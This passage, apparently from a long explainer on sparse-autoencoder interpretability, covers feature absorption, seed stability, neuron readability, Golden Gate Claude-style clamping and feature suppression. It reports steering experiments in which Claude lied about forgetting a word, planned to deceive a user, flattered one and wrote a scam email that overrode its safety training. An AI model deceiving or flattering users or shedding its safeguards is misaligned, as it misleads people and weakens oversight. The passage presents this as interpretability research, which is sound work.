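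The encoder can easily learn this. With the encoder row (1, −1), feature 1 has strength 1 on (1, 0), the activation for a text about some other cat, and strength 0 on (1, 1), the activation for a text about a Siamese. With the row (0, 1.41), feature 2 has strength 0 on the first and 1.41 on the second. Both arrangements reconstruct the activations exactly, so training will favour the one with the lower sparsity penalty. Feature 1 then becomes active on every cat except Siamese ones. Someone who reads its strongest examples will see only cats and label it the cat feature.

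Chanin and colleagues got the same result in a toy experiment with four concepts in 50 dimensions. When the concepts occurred independently, an SAE with four features recovered them perfectly. When concept B occurred only alongside a more common concept A, B's feature absorbed A's direction, and A's feature did not activate when both were present.

To check that this was happening with "short", they measured how much each feature contributes to the direction that a separately trained classifier uses to detect "starts with S". Feature 1085's decoder direction has an overlap of only 0.12 with the classifier's direction, about a fifth of feature 6510's overlap. But 1085 is about five times as active on "short" as 6510 usually is, so it contributes about as much. Setting 1085 to zero hurt the model's ability to name the first letter far more than setting any other feature to zero. This effect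 disappeared when they removed the "starts with S" part of 1085's decoder direction before setting the feature to zero.

They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and no SAE's features recognised first letters as well as the classifiers did. SAEs with few active features tended to have letter features that were rarely wrong but missed many cases, while those with many active features tended to have letter features that missed fewer cases but were wrong more often. First letters are a convenient test because the right answer is never in doubt, but the argument applies to any broad concept with narrower ones inside it. A "dangerous chemicals" feature that doesn't activate on one particular chemical would be much more serious than a first-letter feature that doesn't activate on "short".

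### Concepts without a feature

Some concepts have no feature. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of the boroughs in their largest SAE.

To measure how a concept's rarity affects whether it has its own feature, the researchers checked 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. In all three SAEs, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own feature if it appeared slightly less than once every N tokens, where N is the number of working features. The largest SAE has about 12 million working features, so its threshold is slightly less than once every 12 million tokens. By the same rule, an SAE would need about a billion working features to have the same chance of representing a concept that appears once every billion tokens.

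An SAE's reconstruction can include a concept that has no feature of its own, because several features can represent it together. Templeton and colleagues give the example of an SAE with one feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State, which together identify New York City. Such a combination may be good enough for reading the model, but it is much less useful for suppressing the concept, because turning down either feature would affect many other places.

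### Would another SAE find the same features?

People who label features tend to assume that the features exist in the model before the SAE finds them. One way to test this is to train the same SAE twice. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 features on an MLP layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model. The SAEs saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights.

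To compare the SAEs, Paulo and Belrose paired each feature in one SAE with one in the other so that the average overlap was as high as possible. They did this once with encoder rows and once with decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with an overlap of at least 0.7 each time. Directions that overlap by 0.7 are still about 45 degrees apart, but two random directions in Pythia's 768 dimensions typically overlap by only about 0.04.

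The two SAEs shared 42% of their features. After Paulo and Belrose trained seven more, about 35% of the features in an average SAE still had no match in any of the other eight. In an SAE with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features reappeared with a second seed. Larger SAEs overlapped less, and training longer increased the overlap. SAEs with a ReLU and an L1 penalty were more consistent across seeds than TopK SAEs.

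Many of the unmatched features were interpretable, although their descriptions scored lower on average. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 for detection. The closest feature in the other SAE had an overlap of 0.10 with it and seemed to respond to fragments of words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives one useful way of dividing up the activations, and that its features are not a complete list of the ones the model uses.

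Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, have since found that the features which reappear across seeds carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text. The unstable features have little effect individually and respond mostly to rare details of wording. But groups of them cover the same low-dimensional region of the activations each time, so they aren't pure noise. Each SAE divides that region into features differently.

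In October 2026, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg gave a more optimistic account in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume a strict version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which every activation is exactly a sum of a few directions from a fixed set. They prove that, if the model uses a wide enough range of combinations of these directions, the set is unique in a strong sense. Any smaller set that still describes every activation exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many directions at once. They call the directions in the original set atomic features.

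Even a small SAE should recover the most common atomic features, for a reason that a simple example shows. Suppose you can have only a few words, and each day you see a tree beside a sidewalk. The single word "sidewalktree" might save space, but to describe a tree in a field you would then need a second word, "nosidewalk". You would have been better off with "tree" and "sidewalk".

If this is right, common features should survive changes in the SAE's size and training data. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg tested this on two embedding models, with the same overlap threshold of 0.7. About 70% of the decoder directions in SAEs with 4,096 features had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 features. They also trained SAEs on a full collection of texts and on four subsets of it, such as the data built from Wikipedia. Any two of these SAEs shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. With principal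 component analysis, an older method that finds the directions in which data vary most, the overlap never exceeded 15% and its median was 1%.

These percentages are not much higher than those Paulo and Belrose found discouraging. The difference is mostly in the standard each result is judged against. 42% is poor if SAEs are supposed to find *the* features of a model, but 26% is impressive if they might have found nothing in common, as principal component analysis nearly did. Paulo and Belrose had also seen more overlap between smaller SAEs, and the most frequently active features tended to appear with every seed, as the theory would predict.

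The theory also makes a stronger prediction about splitting. In an SAE with 512 features, the feature for the prefix "a" was active on 96% of the inputs that start with "ab" and 88% of those that start with "ap". With 2,048 features, these figures fell to 24% and 34% as separate features for "ab" and "ap" took over, much as happened with "short". But in the largest SAEs, the broad feature recovered. The dip also disappeared when the small SAEs were allowed as many active features as the large ones, which suggests that the limit on active features causes much of the splitting. Chanin and colleagues also point to the pressure to use few features, but they had concluded that changing an SAE's size or sparsity would not be enough to fix absorption.

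It is too early to say who is right about language models in general. An embedding model produces one vector for a whole text, which may be easier to separate into features than a language model's activations, which change from token to token. In all the studies, frequent features are fairly dependable and rare ones much less so. This is a problem for suppression, because the knowledge that people most want to remove, such as how to make a particular weapon, is rare in ordinary text.

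### Good labels for an untrained network

Heap and colleagues tested whether a high score for a label shows that the SAE has found something the model learned. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. In one version, they replaced every weight with random numbers of the same average and spread. In another, they kept the trained table of starting vectors for tokens and randomised the rest. In a third, they used the weights Pythia had before training. None of the randomised networks can do anything useful with language. As a control, they gave the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's vector.

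They had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model describe 100 features from each SAE and scored the descriptions by fuzzing. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored near chance. In the smallest models, the trained network scored better. Bricken and colleagues had also seen a clear difference, but with a one-layer transformer.

Even in a random network, the word "bridge" always starts from the same vector, and the layers scramble it in the same way each time. So an SAE can learn a feature that is active on "bridge", and the description "the word 'bridge'" will be correct and score well. Heap and colleagues found that features from the random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as you would expect if they stood for more abstract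 ideas.

So a high score means only that the description predicts when the feature is active. The bridge feature's response to Greek sentences and photographs is better evidence that the model has learned a concept, because a detector for a single token would respond to neither.

Researchers can also check how a feature affects the model's output. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, multiply each decoder direction by the model's final table of weights to find which tokens the feature makes more likely. For one feature, the top ten included "freezer", "refrigeration" and "ice". By their criteria, about a quarter of the features in SAEs for Gemma 2 make a coherent group of tokens like this more likely. That share depends on their cut-offs, and the other features may have different effects, such as steering attention towards certain words.

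They tested the method by setting some of these features to zero on the text that activated each one most. The score of the feature's top token typically changed by 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer and model, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for other features of similar size. At least for these features, the label describes an effect on the model. The stronger test is to turn a feature up and see whether the output changes to match its label, as Templeton and colleagues did with the bridge feature.

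### Do researchers need SAEs at all?

SAEs became popular because single neurons seemed impossible to interpret, and early comparisons supported this. Templeton and colleagues found that randomly chosen SAE features were significantly easier to describe than randomly chosen neurons from Claude 3 Sonnet. For 82% of the features they checked, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature, so the SAE's features were not just copies of single neurons.

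In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had given up on neurons too early. He had helped write some of the research that made neurons look hopeless. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he and colleagues treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". They estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. An automated OpenAI study in 2023 explained only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure.

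Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and better models. He thinks much of what looked like a random mixture comes from neurons that extend what they already do. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The combination looks arbitrary if you see only the final result. The 90% figure is imprecise, as Cammarata acknowledges, because it depends on what counts as one job and on how many of the weak activations you include. The Titanic neuron, for instance, also activates weakly on other voyages and steam engines, which is the same difficulty as with the bridge feature.

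Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, followed with measurements on a newer Qwen model. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Given a short description of a neuron, a language model could distinguish passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy, though this is a fairly easy test. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage. They also found some neurons that really are polysemantic.

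*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 38% to 22% while the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if every neuron had a clear label, the list would be too long for anyone to read. inneratom-ai has not yet tested the 90% figure.

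Two Anthropic researchers, Shone and Dunlap (2026), studied what neurons output instead of what activates them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the word "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The texts that activate this neuron seem unrelated, and its automatic description doesn't mention "John", even though its output has that single effect. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

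Part of the disagreement is over what it means for a unit to have one meaning. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists several tests for this, such as whether the unit responds to a coherent set of inputs and whether it has a single causal role. The paper notes that the same unit can pass one test and fail another, which is true of the "John" neuron.

If neurons are as readable as this work suggests, they have advantages over SAE features. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the stream, which researchers can use much like a decoder direction. They don't have to train anything, there is no reconstruction error, and a different seed can't produce a different set of neurons for the same model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but were usually worse at detecting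 harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

But the case for neurons is about the MLP, and most SAEs in this field read the residual stream, which has no neurons. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) doubts that MLP neurons use superposition but expects it in the residual stream, where there is much more need to save space. If she is right, researchers would still need something like an SAE to separate what many neurons and attention layers have written to the stream. Neurons don't make removal simple either. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a single fact wrong.

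## What happens when a feature is turned up, as in Golden Gate Claude?

Turning a feature up tests whether its label also describes how the feature affects the model's output. Changing a model's activations in order to change its output is called steering. Templeton and colleagues steered Claude 3 Sonnet by clamping features, which means holding a feature at a fixed strength regardless of the text.

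### How clamping works

The researchers run the SAE on the activation x, replace one feature's strength, f_i, with a chosen value c, recompute the reconstruction, and add back the original error, x − x̂. The model's later layers then run on the result. They do this at every token of the prompt and the reply.

In the reconstruction, clamping feature i changes only the term f_i d_i, which becomes c d_i. The new activation is

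x′ = (x̂ − f_i d_i + c d_i) + (x − x̂) = x + (c − f_i) d_i

The rest of the reconstruction cancels out, so clamping a feature is the same as adding its decoder direction, multiplied by the change in the feature's strength, to the original activation.

In the two-dimensional example, x was (2.3, 1.6), and feature 1, the "cat" feature, had strength 1 and decoder direction (1, 0). Suppose its highest strength on ordinary text is 1.5, and someone clamps it at 15, ten times that. The new activation is (2.3, 1.6) + (15 − 1) × (1, 0) = (16.3, 1.6). The modified reconstruction is 15 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (16.2, 1.6), and adding back the error of (0.1, 0) gives the same answer, (16.3, 1.6).

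Adding the error back matters because the error is large in the SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet. If the later layers had received only the reconstruction, any odd behaviour might have come from the missing part instead of the clamp. With the error included, clamping a feature at its existing strength changes nothing.

Clamping also erases the feature's information about which tokens involve its concept. A token with "happy" at strength 2 and no "cat" has the activation (1.2, 1.6), and the clamp moves it to (16.2, 1.6). That is only 0.1 from where the token with "cat" ended up, and the difference is reconstruction error. Instead of clamping, some researchers add the same multiple of the decoder direction at every token, which would have kept these two tokens 1.1 apart. When someone clamps the bridge feature, every token in the conversation, including the user's question, carries the same very strong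 signal for the bridge.

### Golden Gate Claude

Templeton and colleagues clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times the highest strength they had seen in the SAE's training data. When asked about its physical form, Claude normally answers that it is an AI model and has none. Anthropic reported that with the feature clamped, Claude replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge".

The research came out on 21 May 2024. Later that week, Anthropic put Golden Gate Claude, a version of the model with the bridge feature turned up, on its website and let anyone talk to it for 24 hours. Anthropic said that if you asked the model how to spend $10, it would recommend driving across the bridge and paying the toll. If you asked for a love story, it would write about a car that couldn't wait to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day.

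Users found that the bridge appeared in almost everything the model wrote. In a blog post, *Golden Gate Claude*, Willison (2024) described asking for names for a pet pelican. The first suggestion was "Golden Gate", to suit the bird's orange colour and "beautiful suspension cables". When he asked for a recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels, the reply had numbered steps and sensible amounts of flour, sugar and chocolate chips, but the ingredients also included a box of baked Golden Gate Bridge bricks and a gallon of seawater. One step involved crossing the bridge by hot air balloon or helicopter.

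Anthropic called the intervention "a precise, surgical change", and contrasted it with telling the model to pretend to be a bridge or training it further on new data. That description fits the change itself, which adds multiples of a single direction at a single layer, but the effects were much less precise. The model could still write grammatical English and lay out a pretzel recipe in the usual format, but the recipe was unusable. Anthropic put a notice under each reply warning users not to expect "reasonable" responses.

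*golden gate claude, round 1* (riceissa, 2024) is a user's published conversation in which the model gave contradictory accounts of its own behaviour. It greeted the user with "Welcome to the Golden Gate Bridge". When asked who it was, it correctly said it was Claude, made by Anthropic, and had no physical form, but added that it was fascinated by the bridge. When asked why it kept mentioning the bridge, it replied, "You're absolutely right, I don't actually keep mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge."

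The user then proposed a game in which the model had to avoid mentioning San Francisco or the bridge for ten replies. The model wrote that it would try "not to mention the iconic San Francisco bridge", and lost several rounds. In one reply it wrote, unprompted, that it would try to leave out "the massive bridge this time". In the last round it described itself as being on the Pacific coast, with the Golden Gate Bridge rising to the west. When the user pointed this out, it wrote that it "clearly cannot resist" mentioning the bridge.

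### Can a model notice that someone is steering it?

A model could make all of these remarks just by reading the conversation, including its own previous replies, which repeatedly mentioned bridges. It mostly admitted to mentioning the bridge after the user had told it so, and it had earlier denied doing so. The remarks therefore don't show that the model was struggling against an urge it could feel.

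In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 38 prompts asking for explanations. They steered each reply by adding an unrelated feature's decoder direction to the model's activations at every token it generated. They adjusted the strength for each feature until the model's first attempt scored about 30 out of 100 on average. Another language model scored the replies and noted where they explicitly started again, with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right".

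The largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, started again in 7.4% of its replies. About half of these second attempts were better than the first, so it corrected itself in 3.8% of all replies. None of the four smaller models reached 1%. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 replies.

In one case, the researchers asked Llama how to calculate probability while turning up a feature for body positions. Its first answer was about standing, sitting and lying down, and scored 0. Llama then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a second answer that scored 75. The second answer was mostly about probability but included a stray reference to Snell's law, which describes how light bends.

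McKenzie and colleagues tested whether the model needs to detect the steering itself in order to correct its answer. They took the off-topic openings of such replies and had the same model continue them without steering. The model restarted its answer in 7 to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2 to 3% in a matched test with steering. About 95% of these restarts succeeded, compared with about 50% with steering. So the off-topic text is enough to trigger a correction, and the steering mostly hinders it.

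Having recent on-topic text to continue accounts for only about half of Llama's improvement after it corrects itself. The researchers measured how well the model stayed on topic while the steering continued. It scored 8.7 with no earlier text to build on, 30.4 after an on-topic passage it had written without steering, and 54.5 after its own correction. The words of the correction may also be better context than an ordinary on-topic passage, or correcting itself may set off some other process inside the model.

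Telling the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic raised the share of replies with a restart from 7.4% to 31.7%, but did not make each restart more likely to succeed. This fits riceissa's game, where the model was told not to mention the bridge and often commented on avoiding it, but rarely managed to.

Models may still sometimes detect a change to their activations directly. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that, in certain situations, models can notice a concept that researchers have added to their activations and name it correctly. But the Golden Gate conversations are not good evidence for this, because the bridge already appeared throughout the text and the model could have noticed it there.

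In a more disturbing experiment, Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature for hatred and slurs at 20 times its maximum activation, and Claude alternated between racist abuse and condemning itself for it. In one reply, it called itself "a deplorable bot". The researchers found this unnerving and thought it suggested some kind of internal conflict. A simpler explanation is that Claude's training had taught it to condemn racist text, and it did the same with text it had written itself.

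### Other features turned up

A landmark is an easy case, because a model can mention a bridge in any reply without having to do anything differently. Templeton and colleagues also turned up features for more abstract things. These are some of their examples:

| Feature | Multiple of its maximum | Request | Usual reply | Reply with the clamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transit infrastructure | 5 | The best way to get to the grocery store down the street | Walk | Walk across the bridge |
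| Sycophantic praise | 5 | An opinion on "Stop and smell the roses", which the user claims to have invented | It's an old saying | The user is "an unmatched genius" |
| Gender bias awareness | 5 | Complete "I asked the nurse a question, and" | A mixture of "she" and "he" | "She" and "her", with a comment on the history of nursing |
| Unsafe code | 5 | A short C program that copies some text | Correct code | Code that reserves one byte too few and never releases the memory |
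| Scam emails | 10 | An email asking someone to send money | A refusal | A plea for $1,000,000 |

The scam email shows that turning up a feature can override a model's safety training. Claude users can't clamp features themselves, and Anthropic points out that anyone with a model's weights can remove its safeguards in much simpler ways.

Two experiments with code are harder to explain as the model changing the subject. One used the code-error feature, which is active on many kinds of bugs. The researchers gave Claude a Python session containing a correct function for adding two numbers, followed by a call to add 1 and 2. With the feature set to three times its maximum, Claude continued the session with an error message instead of the answer. According to the message, Python couldn't add two whole numbers. That is nonsense, but the message was in the right format and fit the code before it.

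The other feature represents addition. It is active on the name of a function that adds numbers, but not if the function multiplies them instead. It is also active on a function that does no adding but calls another one that does. The researchers showed Claude a function that multiplies two numbers and asked what it would return for 1 and 2. Normally, Claude answered 2. With the addition feature clamped at five times its maximum, Claude answered 3, explaining that the function returns the sum of its inputs.

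Turning a feature up can also stop an unwanted behaviour. When a user asks Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, it falsely claims to have done so, even though the word is still in the conversation. The researchers looked at which features were active just before this reply and found one for internal conflicts and dilemmas. When they clamped it at twice its maximum, Claude revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget things. Turning up a feature for openness and honesty also produced a truthful answer. But turning up a feature for secrecy to five times its maximum made Claude plan, in its written reasoning, to lie to the user.

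### Why the multiples are so large

Most of these strengths are far higher than anything the feature reaches on ordinary text. Templeton and colleagues found that they usually had to go beyond the natural range to get interesting results. They suspect this is because they changed only one feature at a time, whereas a feature is normally active alongside several related ones.

The bridge feature is the most active feature on the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", but four others are nearly as active. One responds to the word "bridge" in several languages, one to phrases with "Golden Gate", one to the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and one to the names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu. If all five normally pushed the model equally hard towards talking about the bridge, the bridge feature alone would need five times its usual strength to have the same effect. It would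 also have to outweigh the features for whatever the user had asked about. This is a guess, and the researchers did not test it by clamping the related features together.

There is an upper limit too. At around 100 times the maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as the same token repeated without end. The two-dimensional example suggests one reason. Most transformers rescale the activation to a standard length before each layer reads it, so when one feature becomes very strong, everything else in the activation shrinks. Here the second entry comes entirely from "happy", because the "cat" direction is (1, 0):

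| Strength of "cat" | Activation | After rescaling to length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no clamp) | (2.3, 1.6) | (0.82, 0.57) |
| 15 (10 times the maximum) | (16.3, 1.6) | (0.995, 0.10) |
| 150 (100 times the maximum) | (151.3, 1.6) | (0.9999, 0.01) |

At 100 times the maximum, the later layers receive almost the same vector for every token. These vectors contain little information except the feature, which would explain why the model predicts the same token again and again. In a real model, hundreds of features are active at once and each makes up a smaller part of the activation, which may be why Claude could still write sentences at ten times the maximum.

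Strongly clamping one feature also affects other concepts whose directions overlap with it. In the example, a later layer that measured "happy" with a plain dot product would get 2.66 before the clamp and 11.06 with "cat" clamped at 15. The bridge feature's direction is similar to those of other San Francisco features, so turning it up probably strengthens them too. This may partly explain why Golden Gate Claude wrote so much about fog and sea winds when it was trying to avoid the bridge.

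The range of strengths that has an effect without producing nonsense differs from feature to feature. Templeton and colleagues mostly tried multiples of up to 10 and reported the ones that worked. When McKenzie and colleagues used the same strength for every feature in Llama, some features had hardly any effect and others produced gibberish. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, repeated Anthropic's main experiments with public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. They were able to steer the model, but the results depended heavily on the layer, the strength and the context. They concluded that the method produces compelling demonstrations in selected cases but is often too unreliable for uses where safety depends on it.

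### Does the model normally use the feature this way?

The experiments do show that the feature's direction affects what the model writes, and that the effect fits the label. Templeton and colleagues chose the labels only by looking at text that activates each feature, then turned the features up in prompts where they were inactive. A question about getting to the grocery store doesn't suggest a bridge. If the transit feature had merely been active on text about transport, without influencing the output, Claude's answer would have stayed the same. However, the researchers picked the features and prompts for these demonstrations, so we can't tell from these examples how often a randomly chosen feature would do what its label suggests.

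Anthropic concluded that the features are probably "a faithful part of how the model internally represents the world". Turning a feature up to ten times its maximum is weak evidence for this, because the later layers never receive such a strong signal from ordinary text. Suppose a neuron in a later layer responds to the "cat" feature only when the feature's strength is above 5. On ordinary text, the feature never exceeds 1.5, so it can't activate this neuron. At 15 it does, and the neuron may then change the output in a way that the feature normally never would. The output would still be about cats, but the feature would have affected it through a route that the model doesn't otherwise use.

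The researchers noted that Claude's racist replies when the hatred feature was turned up didn't mean that it would normally write such things. They added that turning up the feature may have forced Claude to do something its training had taught it to resist. Likewise, the sycophantic-praise feature shows that Claude can flatter people, but not how often it does.

Studying features at their natural strengths gives better evidence of how a model normally uses them. Templeton and colleagues had Claude run code that really adds numbers and estimated how much each active feature contributed to its answer. The addition feature was among the top ten. Together with the clamping experiment, this is fairly good evidence that Claude uses the feature when it works out what such code does. The Golden Gate demonstration includes no comparable test.

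The demonstration also doesn't show that turning the feature down would stop Claude from talking about the bridge. If someone switched off the bridge feature while Claude was reading "The Golden Gate Bridge", the other four features would still be active, including the one for phrases with "Golden Gate".

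## What does it mean to suppress a feature, and why is setting it to zero often too weak?

Researchers have at least four ways to turn a feature down. All of them subtract a multiple of the feature's decoder direction from the activation, but they differ in how much they subtract and on which tokens.

### Four kinds of suppression

Zero ablation clamps the feature to zero. Putting c = 0 into the clamping formula gives

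x′ = x − f_i d_i

Setting a feature's activation f_i to zero removes only what the SAE attributes to that feature. On a token where the feature is inactive, f_i is already zero, so nothing changes.

Negative clamping sets the feature to a value below zero, say −s:

x′ = x − (f_i + s) d_i

The encoder never produces a negative strength, but Templeton and colleagues point out that researchers can still set one by hand, which makes the decoder add a negative multiple of the feature's direction. Setting the strength to −s moves every token by at least s, even tokens unrelated to the concept. A conditional clamp avoids this by applying the negative value only on tokens where the feature is active.

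Directional ablation ignores the feature's strength. It measures how much of the activation lies along the decoder direction and subtracts all of it. For a decoder direction of length 1, the formula is

x′ = x − (x · d_i) d_i

Here is what each method does to the "cat" feature in the two-dimensional example, where its decoder direction is (1, 0):

| Method | "Cat" and "happy": (2.3, 1.6) | "Happy" alone: (1.2, 1.6) | Neither: (0, 1) |
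|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | (1.3, 1.6) | (1.2, 1.6) | (0, 1) |
| Clamp to −1.3 on every token | (0, 1.6) | (−0.1, 1.6) | (−1.3, 1) |
| Clamp to −1.3 where the feature is active | (0, 1.6) | (1.2, 1.6) | (0, 1) |
| Directional ablation | (0, 1.6) | (0, 1.6) | (0, 1) |

Zero ablation leaves 1.3 of the original 2.3 along the "cat" direction. Of this, 1.2 comes from the "happy" feature, which has direction (0.6, 0.8) and strength 2. The other 0.1 is reconstruction error, because "cat" has a true strength of 1.1 but zero ablation subtracts only the SAE's estimate of 1.

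A clamp to −1.3 brings the total to zero, but only on this token. The "cat" feature is inactive on the second activation, so the conditional clamp does nothing and 1.2 remains. The unconditional clamp also pushes the third activation to −1.3, although that one had no component along the "cat" direction.

Whether the remaining 1.2 matters depends on how later layers read the stream. Suppose a later layer detects "cat" with the vector (1, −0.75), which does not respond to "happy". After zero ablation it reads 0.1, so the concept is almost gone and the 1.2 was only interference from "happy". Directional ablation would be a mistake here because it would change this reading to −1.2 and shorten the contribution of "happy" from (1.2, 1.6) to (0, 1.6).

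But suppose the later layer takes a plain dot product with (1, 0). The result is still 1.3 after zero ablation, more than half its original value. Or suppose the third feature's label is wrong, and the feature really stands for happy cats. Then the 1.2 is the concept itself. The arithmetic is the same in all these cases, so you need labelled text or an experiment on the model's output to distinguish them.

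Zeroing is also a much smaller change than the amplifications that made Claude talk about bridges. If the "cat" feature never exceeds 1.5 on ordinary text, zeroing it changes its activation by at most 1.5. Clamping it at ten times its maximum changed the activation by 14.

### Exact erasure with labelled examples

If researchers have examples labelled for whether a concept is present, they don't have to guess at a direction. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that no linear classifier can detect a concept if, and only if, the average activation is the same with the concept as without it. Here, "detect" means doing better than a classifier that always makes the same guess.

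Many changes to the activations would equalise the averages. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that moves the activations least, measured by average squared distance, among all changes that combine a linear map with a constant shift:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average activation. W rescales the data so that they vary equally in every direction, a step called whitening. P picks out the part that is correlated with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that when a concept is either present or absent, this removes at most one direction in the rescaled space.

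Suppose a text has four equally common kinds of token, with "cat" and "happy" each either absent or present at strength 1:

| Token | Before | Directional ablation | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
| "Cat" | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
| "Happy" | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0.8) | (1.1, 0.8) |
| Both | (1.6, 0.8) | (0, 0.8) | (1.1, 0.8) |

Both methods make tokens with "cat" identical to tokens without it. But LEACE keeps the step from a neutral token to a happy one at (0.6, 0.8), while directional ablation cuts it to (0, 0.8). LEACE also moves the activations less, by an average squared distance of 0.25, compared with 0.98 for directional ablation. The 0.5 it leaves along the "cat" direction carries no information, because every token has it.

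LEACE can do this because it uses labels. From the arithmetic alone, we could not tell whether the overlap between the happy and cat directions was interference or reflected a real association between the concepts. The labels show that happy tokens in these data are no more likely than others to involve cats, so the overlap must be interference.

If the activations average to zero and vary equally in all directions, the rescaling does nothing and LEACE reduces to directional ablation along the line between the two averages. *MidSteer* (2026) proves the corresponding result for steering that aims to delete a concept. Directional ablation therefore erases a concept exactly under a strong assumption about the data, which the four tokens above don't satisfy.

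LEACE's guarantee covers only linear classifiers. For example, some measurement of the activation might always be 0 when a concept is absent. When the concept is present, it might be 1 three times out of four and −3 the fourth time. Both averages are 0, so the concept passes the test. But the rule "anything other than 0" detects the concept every time, and a later non-linear layer can learn such a rule.

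*Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that even a linear measurement can remain useful for ranking. In this example, a random token with the concept scores higher than a random token without it 75% of the time. Belrose and colleagues worry less about non-linear detection because other research suggests that networks mostly store features in linear subspaces. That is a reasonable first guess, but it depends on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds only for some concepts.

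### Why the concept survives

The most common reason is probably that other features carry the same concept. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, studied a feature that is active only on apostrophes. They lowered the activation along the feature's direction just far enough to switch the feature off. Their SAEs use the same vector for encoding and decoding, so this is the same as zero ablation. The score for "s", the next token you would expect after an apostrophe, fell the most.

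But the feature is not active on every apostrophe. The SAE has another for words like "I'll" and "they'll", and a third for words like "don't" and "won't". Someone who zeroed the first feature and looked only at possessives might wrongly conclude that they had removed apostrophes from the model.

The same researchers also tried changing several features at once. They gave the model a sentence in which Alice and Bob go to the store and Alice gives a snack to someone, which the model should complete with "Bob". They then replaced the strengths of selected features with their strengths in a version of the sentence that has "Vanessa" in place of "Bob". This is also clamping, but to values from another text instead of to zero. They changed a group of features to make the predictions match those for the Vanessa sentence, but needed fewer changes than with principal component analysis.

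Absorption, where a narrow feature takes over some of a broad feature's cases, causes a similar failure that is harder to notice. The broad feature doesn't activate in those cases, so neither zero ablation nor conditional clamping has any effect on them.

A concept can also be present in the reconstruction error, which no feature captures. Researchers normally add this error back after clamping, so its contents reach the later layers unchanged. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the contents of this error in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, using public SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B.

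The researchers found that a linear function of the original activation alone could predict between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. Shrinkage doesn't explain this, because the predicted error mostly points in a different direction from the activation. They think SAEs are failing to learn large linear regions of the activation space.

They then split one SAE's error into the part the formula predicts and the rest, and trained a new SAE on each. The features from the predictable part were about five percentage points more interpretable than those from the rest. In the middle layers, the predictable part also shrank as SAEs got larger, while the rest stayed about the same size. This suggests that the predictable part contains features the SAE has not yet learned, and that the rest contains fewer of them.

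Both parts affected the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, so the model uses what is in the error. These results make it plausible that a suppressed concept survives there. But Engels and colleagues did not look for any particular concept in the error or try to suppress one, so their results don't show how often that happens.

Finally, later layers can bring the concept back. Templeton and colleagues suspect that many features in large models are spread over several layers, which they call cross-layer superposition, because it makes little difference to training which layer computes them. A clamp at a middle layer can't remove the part of a feature that later layers add.

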